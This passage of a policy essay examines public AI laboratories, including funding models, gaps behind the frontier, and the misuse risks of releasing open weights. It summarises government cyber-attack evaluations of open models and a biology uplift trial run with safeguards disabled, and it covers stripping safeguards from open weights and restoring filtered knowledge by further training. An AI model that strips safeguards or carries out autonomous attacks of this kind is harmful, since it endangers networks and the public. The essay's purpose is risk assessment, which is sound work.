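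CFG calls its approach to open source "adaptive". If the next models could help someone design biological weapons, the laboratory would build closed models in its upper tier. If companies kept releasing open models near the frontier, it would spend less on training its own from scratch and more on improving theirs. Some open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier, which on CFG's reasoning weakens the case for spending most of the budget on a machine to train frontier models. Safety research also needs many chips, however.

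### A company instead of a laboratory

Tan and colleagues think a CERN for AI would fail because it would lack a product. They rate research consortia and CERN-style proposals highly for public value and national control but judge that neither can compete with the leading companies. Such projects have little access to risk capital, follow many separate research agendas, and worry more about copyright than their private rivals do. They think this produces publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses.

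Their alternative is a "Public AI Company" in which each country takes part through a national body, such as Mistral in France or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain. The company would pretrain shared models and sell access through one interface. National bodies would adapt the models to their own languages and run them locally, as national airlines fly Airbus planes under their own colours. The company would begin with at most four laboratories and have no permanent national quotas. If it missed its targets, it would shut down in an orderly way.

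Market shares support the diagnosis. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's assistant had less than 4% even in France. But Mistral was a company with a product and good engineers, so becoming a company is not enough. Tan and colleagues accept this and want governments to promise early purchases.

Airbus is an encouraging precedent but a slow one. European governments founded it in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Its first customers included national airlines that governments could influence, whereas hundreds of millions of people choose their own chatbot. *Airbus for AI* acknowledges these differences. It also notes that some finished AI models can be downloaded, unlike the Boeing airliners of the 1960s.

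The company could start with ten people and 100,000 GPU hours, worth about $150,000, and spend three months building a first product from existing open models. Joshua Tan and colleagues argue that enough good open models already exist for this, and that a $2 billion training run should come later, if at all. This proposal, the most practical in any of the plans, resembles Tan's Public AI Inference Utility. The Utility's experience suggests that attracting users will be harder than building the service.

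Tan and colleagues do not promise open release. They call open source "a mode of production, not a business model" and want the company to supply the income that open projects lack. The company would have reason to publish because it would need allies among open-source developers, but its need for paying customers would be a reason not to.

One way out is to treat the national bodies as public utilities. Electricity networks in many countries work under a rule that sets how much they may collect from customers in a year:

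R = O + D + r × B

R is the permitted revenue, O the running costs, D the value the equipment loses that year, B the equipment's value at the start of the year, and r a rate of return the regulator chooses. Suppose an AI utility buys €3 billion of chips that last three years, spends €300 million a year running them, and may earn 7%. In the first year it can collect €300 million + €1 billion + €210 million, or €1.51 billion. The €210 million is profit, which the utility earns for owning the chips rather than for keeping the model secret.

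Under this system, a utility could publish its weights and still recover its costs, as long as customers or taxpayers had to pay the charge. If customers could move to a cheaper host running the same free model, the utility would lose that income. Tan and colleagues suggest that regulators might count new equipment towards B only if the utility publishes weights or accepts an independent audit, so a utility that chose the audit could keep its model closed. The formula also gives the utility more profit when it buys more chips, whether or not it needs them, which is a well-known fault of this kind of regulation.

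Owners can also sell a company. Silo AI had trained its models on public supercomputers before AMD bought it for $665 million, a sale Tan and colleagues cite as a warning about subsidising private firms. Governments would need a veto over takeovers to prevent a similar sale of the Public AI Company.

### The Oxford blueprint's chips, people and data

The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and 28 colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, addresses "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot reach the frontier alone. They say that such a country, on its own, must either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit its use of AI and grow weaker. They conclude that only a partnership would give it a frontier model it could control and afford.

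The Oxford blueprint rejects the cheaper option of using free models for four main reasons. Licences can forbid some uses, as Meta's does for most military work. Governments may stop companies from publishing weights once the models threaten national security. The leading companies may pull further ahead as they reinvest their income. Countries that use older models also lose productivity in the meantime. The second risk is serious, but a year later governments had not stopped publication, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The blueprint is also inconsistent about how far behind open models were, giving three months for some abilities in one place and more than six months in another.

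Pooling chips for training makes sense because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many countries use it. Ten countries can share one training run, though each still has to pay to answer its own citizens' questions. But there are few chips to pool. The blueprint's chart of computing power in October 2025 shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The chart covers only the clusters that Epoch AI knows of, so the proportions are more useful than the totals. By this count, the other six G7 countries together had about 7% of America's capacity, and most of it was already in use for other work.

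The best-known claim in the blueprint is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The sample was the 100 most-cited people who use the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar. The count would include a scientist who left France for California thirty years ago, and one from Russia or Iran, which are unlikely members of the partnership. Citations also favour older researchers, who may not have recent experience of training a large model.

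The figure shows that the United States imports much of its talent, but not how many of these people would come back. CFG reports that 71% of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe stay to work there and more than 13% leave for the United States. It suspects that the very best leave more often. A laboratory that paid well and had enough chips could keep more of them, but private companies can raise their offers faster than a treaty organisation.

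Companies pay experts, such as doctors and programmers, to write and grade examples for post-training. Members of a partnership could share this cost and all use the examples. Countries could also contribute records that companies cannot get. This is a good use of pooled money because post-training is where Apertus was weakest. The blueprint is less convincing on pretraining text. Most of this text is already public, according to the blueprint, but companies will often train on public text that a law-abiding international project has to leave out.

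Abecassis and colleagues let the founding countries decide how open the models should be. The countries could license the models, run them centrally, publish them, or combine these options. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. It also offers local companies "privileged" access, which would be worth little if everyone could download the models. Members' rights might grow with their contributions, whereas CERN publishes its results for everyone.

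The paper makes one argument for wider access. A single government can easily decide to keep a technology to itself, whereas partners with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it from everyone else. That is plausible, but the same partners might find it just as hard to agree to publish a model.

### Can pooled public money reach the frontier?

The table shows how much training each project's chips could do in a year at 40% efficiency. The figures are based on H100-class chips for EFAI and, for the last two rows, Nvidia's newer B200, which performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Experiments and failed runs would use part of this computing capacity.

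| Project | AI chips | FLOP in a year | Training runs the size of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | 1,400, of mixed ages | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| EFAI | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 140 |
| CFG's laboratory | 400,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 570 |

CFG wanted to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, and its figure of 200,000 superchips was about right. Nvidia puts 36 superchips in a rack that draws around 130 kilowatts, so 200,000 would need about 720 megawatts, well above CFG's estimate of 470. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the EU had ordered the chips in 2024 and built as fast as xAI, it would now own one of the largest AI supercomputers in the world, though the leading companies each have several large sites.

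Europe could have afforded the plan's cost of about €10.5 billion a year, or 0.06% of the EU's economic output. By comparison, EU governments agreed to borrow more than €700 billion during the pandemic.

Staying at the frontier is much harder than reaching it once. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the cost of the leading computer cluster grows 1.9-fold each year. If CFG's laboratory kept up, its second three-year budget would be about €216 billion, roughly seven times the first. Governments can find €30 billion for an important project, but they don't usually increase a budget that much in three years. CERN plans its machines over decades on fairly steady contributions.

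The blueprint's cost projections are probably too low. It projects that the leading cluster's hardware will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At CFG's prices, the chips and networking for a site with the power of Colossus 2 would cost about €24 billion, more than four times the projection for 2026. The blueprint warns that its figures are unreliable and cites much higher forecasts in a note.

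The blueprint cites forecasts that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. In November 2026 Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That borrowing alone is roughly 25 times CFG's annual budget.

Delay adds to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The EU asked for bids 17 months after announcing the gigafactory fund, and in that time quarterly sales of computing power grew almost fourfold. Growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and a further slowdown would help latecomers.

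Abecassis and colleagues reply that success doesn't depend only on money. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the best models while spending less, and a partnership could likewise bet on new methods. This is a good reason to fund research, and EFAI seems to have adopted it, but it is a poor basis for a lasting lead, especially for an open laboratory. If its researchers published a method that cut the cost of training by 90%, the companies would use it too, on far more chips. The laboratory could keep its advantage only by keeping the method secret. An open project might therefore change how all the leading developers work without becoming one of them.

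Pooled public money could plausibly buy a place at the frontier for a year or two if the project matched CFG's scale and EU institutions moved faster than they have so far. Governments have not agreed to fund anything near that scale.

### A fixed distance behind

A public laboratory could instead try to stay, say, 18 months behind the leading models, as insurance against companies ending their free releases. This would be much cheaper, because developers learn over time to train equally good models with less computation.

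Suppose the leading training run costs F and this cost grows by a factor g each year, while the cost of training a model of any given quality falls by a factor h each year. A laboratory that can spend B on one run will be behind by L years:

L = ln(F / B) / ln(g × h)

The blueprint uses g = 2.4 and puts the leading run at $2.8 billion in 2027. For h, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level halves about every eight months, which makes h about 2.8. EFAI's GPU hours are worth $200 million to $300 million a year at $2 to $3 each. If it put half of them, say $125 million, into one language model in 2027, then

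L = ln(22.4) / ln(6.7) ≈ 1.6 years.

If the leading run really costs four times the blueprint's projection, the gap is about 2.4 years.

This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that the laboratory's staff know as much as the companies' staff do. Chinese developers, who stay only months behind the Americans with fewer advanced chips, show how much this knowledge matters. Apertus, which had a small team and a short schedule, was more than two years behind on some tests.

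By the same formula, a laboratory with an annual budget fixed at B would fall another five or six months behind each year. To stay 18 months behind, it would have to spend about 6% of the cost of the leading run, or $160 million in 2027, $380 million in 2028 and over $2 billion in 2030 if the trend lasts. EFAI's allowance is the same 100 million hours in each of its five years. Faster chips would do more computing in those hours, but probably not enough to keep the gap from growing. Governments that want this kind of insurance should agree from the start that the annual payment will rise.

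### Good enough for public services

Most public offices need a model that can translate a permit or answer a question about waste collection. These tasks don't get harder each year, so the offices don't need a frontier model or one that stays a fixed distance behind the frontier.

A fixed task becomes cheaper for the public over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs €1 today would cost 8 cents in a year and about half a cent in two. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

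This is the cost of using a model, so 13 should not be used as h in the formula above. The cost falls because developers train better small models, and private companies have trained most of those. The trend is therefore at least as good a reason to download somebody else's model as to build one. Still, it means that a public team with a flat budget can reach any fixed standard if it keeps working.

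An OpenAI model gives Zurich's residents good answers 87% of the time. If Zurich decides that is enough, a public team two years behind should reach the same level around 2028. Without needing 400,000 chips, a single country could pay for this alone, or several could share the work through a loose alliance, such as the "NATO of AI" that model builders discussed in Lausanne.

As their standards rise, residents who use a better assistant at home may lose patience with the city's. But a public office can explain why it chose a cheaper or more private model, which will still translate a permit correctly.

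A tax office that looks for fraud, or an agency that protects hospitals from hackers, has to cope with whatever AI its opponents use, so the standard it needs rises with the frontier. A model two years behind may not be good enough, however cheap it becomes. CFG has such work in mind when it includes cybersecurity among the projects for its closed upper tier. If a public laboratory built a frontier model for the defenders and then published it, the attackers could download it the same day.

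## Releasing public models openly and the risk of misuse

When a public laboratory publishes a model, anyone can use it, including people who want to do harm. The public models released so far have added little danger, because anyone can already download more capable ones. Releasing a frontier model from a CERN for AI could be much more dangerous, and the member governments could not take it back if they had misjudged the risk.

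### What publication gives up

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse, close a user's account, strengthen the model's safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Users get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the company can respond when it notices.

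In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case against releasing some models openly. They accepted that open source has done far more good than harm for most software, and that the models of 2023 had probably not reached the most dangerous level. But they expected later models to help non-experts obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not publish such models, at least at first.

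They treat AI differently from other software because flaws in a model take longer to find and are harder to fix. In an open-source program, volunteers can often fix a flaw quickly once someone finds it. Nobody has to install the corrected version of a model, so a criminal who finds the flaw useful will keep using the old one.

Seger and colleagues suggest other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers, or submit its decisions to democratic oversight. These options would serve science and accountability fairly well, but they would not let a hospital run the model on its own machines or let speakers of a small language adapt it without asking permission. Restricted access can also fail. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked a week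 later.

The argument also applies to some models behind the frontier. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out, so a public laboratory cannot make its releases safe just by staying 18 months behind the leading companies.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reply that a model's danger means little without a comparison. They want to know its marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They set out six steps for estimating it:

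1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven earlier studies of misuse checked against these steps were incomplete. They did not show that open models had made misuse worse, though they were not necessarily wrong.

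Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and victims had already suffered. Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known open image models, was trained on LAION's data.

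A simple formula helps explain why careful people still disagree about rarer and larger harms:

added harm per year = n × (q₁ − q₀) × H

The expected harm a new model adds depends on how many people try to cause a disaster, how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and how much harm a success would do. Suppose 100 people a year try to cause a disaster that would kill a million, and a new model makes each of them 40% more likely to succeed than with existing tools. If each person's chance with existing tools was one in a million, the model adds 40 expected deaths a year. If it was one in ten thousand, the model adds 4,000. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real starting chance to within a factor of 100. Open release could also lead more people to try, but this example keeps the number at 100.

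People who want to restrict a model therefore need evidence that it makes real users more likely to succeed in causing harm, not just that it scores well on a biology exam. People who want to publish it need evidence that any such increase is tolerable, even for extreme harms, or that the model helps defenders more than attackers and does so in time. An experiment that finds no effect supports publication only if it was large enough to detect one.

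### Evidence from biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

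Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though chance could explain the difference. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

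This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it 2.6-fold.

The experiment is relevant to open models because the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off, roughly as if someone had removed an open model's safeguards. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any of them. But these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may not have some of these weaknesses. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who have fewer practical skills to learn.

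### Evidence from hacking

Computer attacks are easier to test because researchers can give a model a simulated network and let it work alone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes such tests, which the British and American governments' AI institutes ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before the company published its weights.

One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and 28.5 for the best American closed models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Another test used 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading closed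 models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

These results put K3 well behind the frontier, but the comparison probably understates how much K3 adds to what attackers can already do. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, which members of the public cannot do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. On the other hand, the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route in.

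Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also found that closed models were clearly ahead on the hardest tests. K3 seemed weaker in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge. Its gap with closed models may be shrinking on some long tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for software flaws is therefore out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is harder to justify when anyone with enough chips can download and run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself. Their six steps are still the right way to redo the estimate.

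Defenders gain from open models too. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to a company, and security teams can practise against the tools that attackers use. Safety researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and they can repeat an experiment years later because no company can retire their copy. Seger and colleagues propose giving selected researchers some of this access without publishing the weights, but a developer could then turn away its critics.

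Defenders' success against attackers depends on their speed as well as their tools. They have to fix every important flaw because an attacker needs only one, and small organisations can take months to install a patch. Publishing a model to everyone on the same day gives defenders no time to use it before attackers can.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The open release of LAION-5B, LAION's best-known dataset, caused real harm, but it also allowed outsiders to discover the problem. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside checks had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations.

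Anyone who downloaded the dataset's pictures in bulk to train a model would have stored illegal images, probably without knowing it. LAION distributed only links and captions for pictures already on the web, and the suspected links made up fewer than one in a million of its 5.8 billion entries. Each illegal image records a crime against a child, so the small proportion does not excuse distributing the links.

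The contamination came from poor checking, and it spread because the dataset was public. People had about 21 months to copy the dataset and train models on it, and withdrawing it did not change those copies or models.

Openness also made the discovery possible, because it let Thiel search LAION-5B. No outsider can search the private collections behind most commercial image generators. Some of those collections may contain the same images, since companies collect pictures from the same web. But public inspection helped only when LAION acted on the findings. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already reported pornographic and racist material in LAION's previous, smaller dataset, which was also public.

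A public laboratory could have avoided much of this by checking its data against child-protection organisations' lists before publication. It could also have shown the data to independent auditors first. They would probably have caught the problem without spreading it, but only if the laboratory had chosen people as persistent as Birhane and Thiel, who did not need LAION's approval.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what filtering can do

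Developers can try to keep dangerous abilities out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. Safeguards added afterwards mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Users of an open model can undo that, but it is harder for them to give the model an ability it never learned.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to reduce the risk of misuse in its open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises in post-training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

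Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, giving each model three attempts per task. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

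Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, the score would have risen by 57 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released K3.1 Pro is still far better at this work than K3 from three months earlier.

The modest effect probably has two causes. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, because a model that can find and repair a flaw has much of the ability needed to exploit one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. Moonshot's results do not show how much more it would have achieved by filtering from the start.

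The 81% also applies only to Moonshot's test. K3 solved a third of these tasks, which come with the program's source code and a hint, but it never gained full control in the governments' browser test.

Moonshot holds that its open models should not push hacking ability beyond what already exists. It says its K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that skills should spread gradually so that defenders can use them too. Closed models are a poor baseline, because an attacker has to get past their safeguards and avoid the company's notice. DeepSeek's model is a better baseline because it is also open. It scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro added little by that measure.

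If every developer measures its model's added risk against the latest rival model, however, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in risk. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, developed the framework jointly.

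### Filtering knowledge of biology

Filtering seems to work better for specialised scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some with data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. The filter searched for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small language model then examined the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8–9% of all documents.

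The filtered models knew much less about the excluded subjects and performed as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after initial training.

They point out that 300 million tokens is not much for somebody who has the chips and skills. The larger obstacle may be finding good text, since experts would have to collect it. Even a filtered model can use dangerous information that a user gives it, and filtering does little to prevent behaviour that requires no specialised knowledge, such as abusive language.

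These models were small by current standards. By the 6ND rule, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the computation for Apertus 70B. Larger models might infer more of the missing knowledge from harmless text. Filtering would remain practical for them, since it took less than 1% of the training computation here, and that share falls as models grow because the filter reads each document once whatever the size of the model. The loss of useful biology is a bigger concern for a public laboratory, because doctors and medical researchers may want to adapt its models.

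Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with DNA and proteins rather than text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on many viruses. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it further on the missing data. It is unclear how much protection the filter had given, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

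A laboratory could filter its training data to make two versions of a model, one to publish and one for approved users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that a developer could restore the filtered-out knowledge fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. Another method confines the knowledge to a small group of weights during training, which the developer then deletes from the public copy.

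Filtering training data gives a state-funded laboratory a power that citizens may not want it to have. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same techniques can suppress any information the developer dislikes, and that a filtered public dataset also affects every other model trained on it. A government could use filtering to remove criticism of itself as easily as information about dangerous viruses.

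Publishing the training data would normally show what a laboratory had filtered out, but a list of the removed documents would also show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and kept the removed documents private. A public laboratory could do the same, publish its filtering rules, and let auditors from outside the government inspect the removed documents.

### Why capability matters

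Apertus needs few of these precautions. It scored only a little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and anyone who wanted help with an attack would download K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's model instead. The advantages Apertus has over those models, documented training data and a better command of Romansh, are of little use to an attacker.

A public model that adds little risk because better models are already available also adds little general ability, which weakens the case for building it. But much of what users want from a public model, such as permission to inspect it and support for their language, does not require it to be unusually capable. A public laboratory can offer these things without taking on the risks of frontier models.

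A CERN for AI could not use this excuse if it reached the frontier. Its model could do things that no downloadable model could, and releasing it would give everyone those abilities at once, with safeguards that users could remove. Tse and colleagues would base the precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. They ask for light checks on models well behind these, standard tests on models level with them, and outside audits and continuous monitoring for any that exceed them.

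Wanting a public model as insurance makes the problem harder. If companies stopped publishing weights, the public laboratory's next model might become the most capable one anybody could download. Its release would then be both most useful and most dangerous. Governments might even have told companies to stop for safety reasons, and would then have to decide whether their own laboratory should publish.

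Anthropic avoids part of this dilemma by offering one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched in November 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A laboratory bound to publish its weights could not copy this arrangement, because anyone could remove the safeguards from the public form. It could publish a filtered model and keep a fuller one for approved users, but the fuller model would be closed.

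Closed models can also be recalled after release. The US government abruptly withdrew earlier versions of Fable and Mythos over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. People worried about misuse can cite this as proof that recalls work. Supporters of public AI can reply that one government took a service away from users everywhere, and that this is the dependence they want to end. Both are right, and no release policy can both guarantee users permanent access to a model and let a government withdraw it in an emergency.

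### The AI Act's rules for open models

EU law treats open models more leniently unless they are very large. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it also must not charge for the model, so a laboratory that sold licences would lose the exemption.

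The exemption ends at the "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also add smaller models to the category. Developers of models in this category must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Apertus 70B is below the threshold, but the EU's own EUROPA project might cross it, since its computing grant exceeds the threshold by about a fifth.

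Some of these duties are poorly suited to open models. A developer cannot report incidents it never hears about, and protecting a model from theft has little purpose after publication. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are already published, that would only stop new downloads from official sites. The useful duties apply before release. The Act requires the developer of a model above the threshold to examine the risks before publishing it, but does not forbid publication.

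Training compute is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI's researchers estimated, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is about as capable as one trained with eight times as much two years ago. A public laboratory could stay under the limit each year and still publish increasingly dangerous models, so it should test what its models can do even if the law doesn't require it.

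### Release options for a public laboratory

A public laboratory has at least four options, and it could choose a different one for each model.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the laboratory change its mind? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone with suitable machines | No | Defenders get no time to prepare |
| Delayed release | Selected users first, everyone later | Only before publication | The model ages while most users wait |
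| Tiered access | The public through a service with safeguards; approved users get more | Yes, unless the weights leak | The laboratory decides whom to trust |
| Data and code without weights | Anyone who can pay to train the model again | No | Small organisations get nothing they can run |

Full release suits models like Apertus, which are clearly less capable than others already available. The laboratory should still check the data for illegal material and test the weights with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

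Delaying release gives defenders a head start. Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay would affect most public services little, but it would be a greater problem for researchers who wanted to study current methods. At present, waiting three or four months might also give another company's open model time to catch up, which would reduce the marginal risk of publication. The laboratory could not count on that if other companies were waiting too.

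Tiered access gives the most control. CFG proposes it for its most capable models, while LAION's petition left it out. But a country could lose access to a shared service after a political dispute, and even a well-run service would need staff to vet applicants for as long as it operated. The secure national copies that Sastry and colleagues consider would reduce the risk of losing access, but each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

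**Publishing data and code without weights** gives less protection against misuse than it appears to. Repeating a project like Apertus would cost tens of millions of dollars, which would stop a lone criminal but not a large company or a hostile state. The protection also weakens as training costs fall. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022. Meanwhile, the hospital and the small-language group could not afford to train the model from the published data and code. This option works better for sharing datasets and training methods that are useful on their own than for sharing a finished model.

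The laboratory should probably release models in full when they add little to what people can already download, and delay releasing the rest, with tiered access during the delay. If tests showed that a model could substantially help with a biological attack, the laboratory should keep it closed until defences improved, even if that took years.

The founders of a CERN for AI would have to write an exception for dangerous models into its treaty. CERN's convention requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, and if the new treaty copied that clause without an exception, the new laboratory might have no lawful way to withhold a dangerous model. A vague exception would be nearly as bad, since member governments could use it to keep a valuable model for their own companies. The treaty could require outside evaluators to publish their reasons for each delay, as far as safety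 allows, and could make each delay expire unless the evaluators renewed it.
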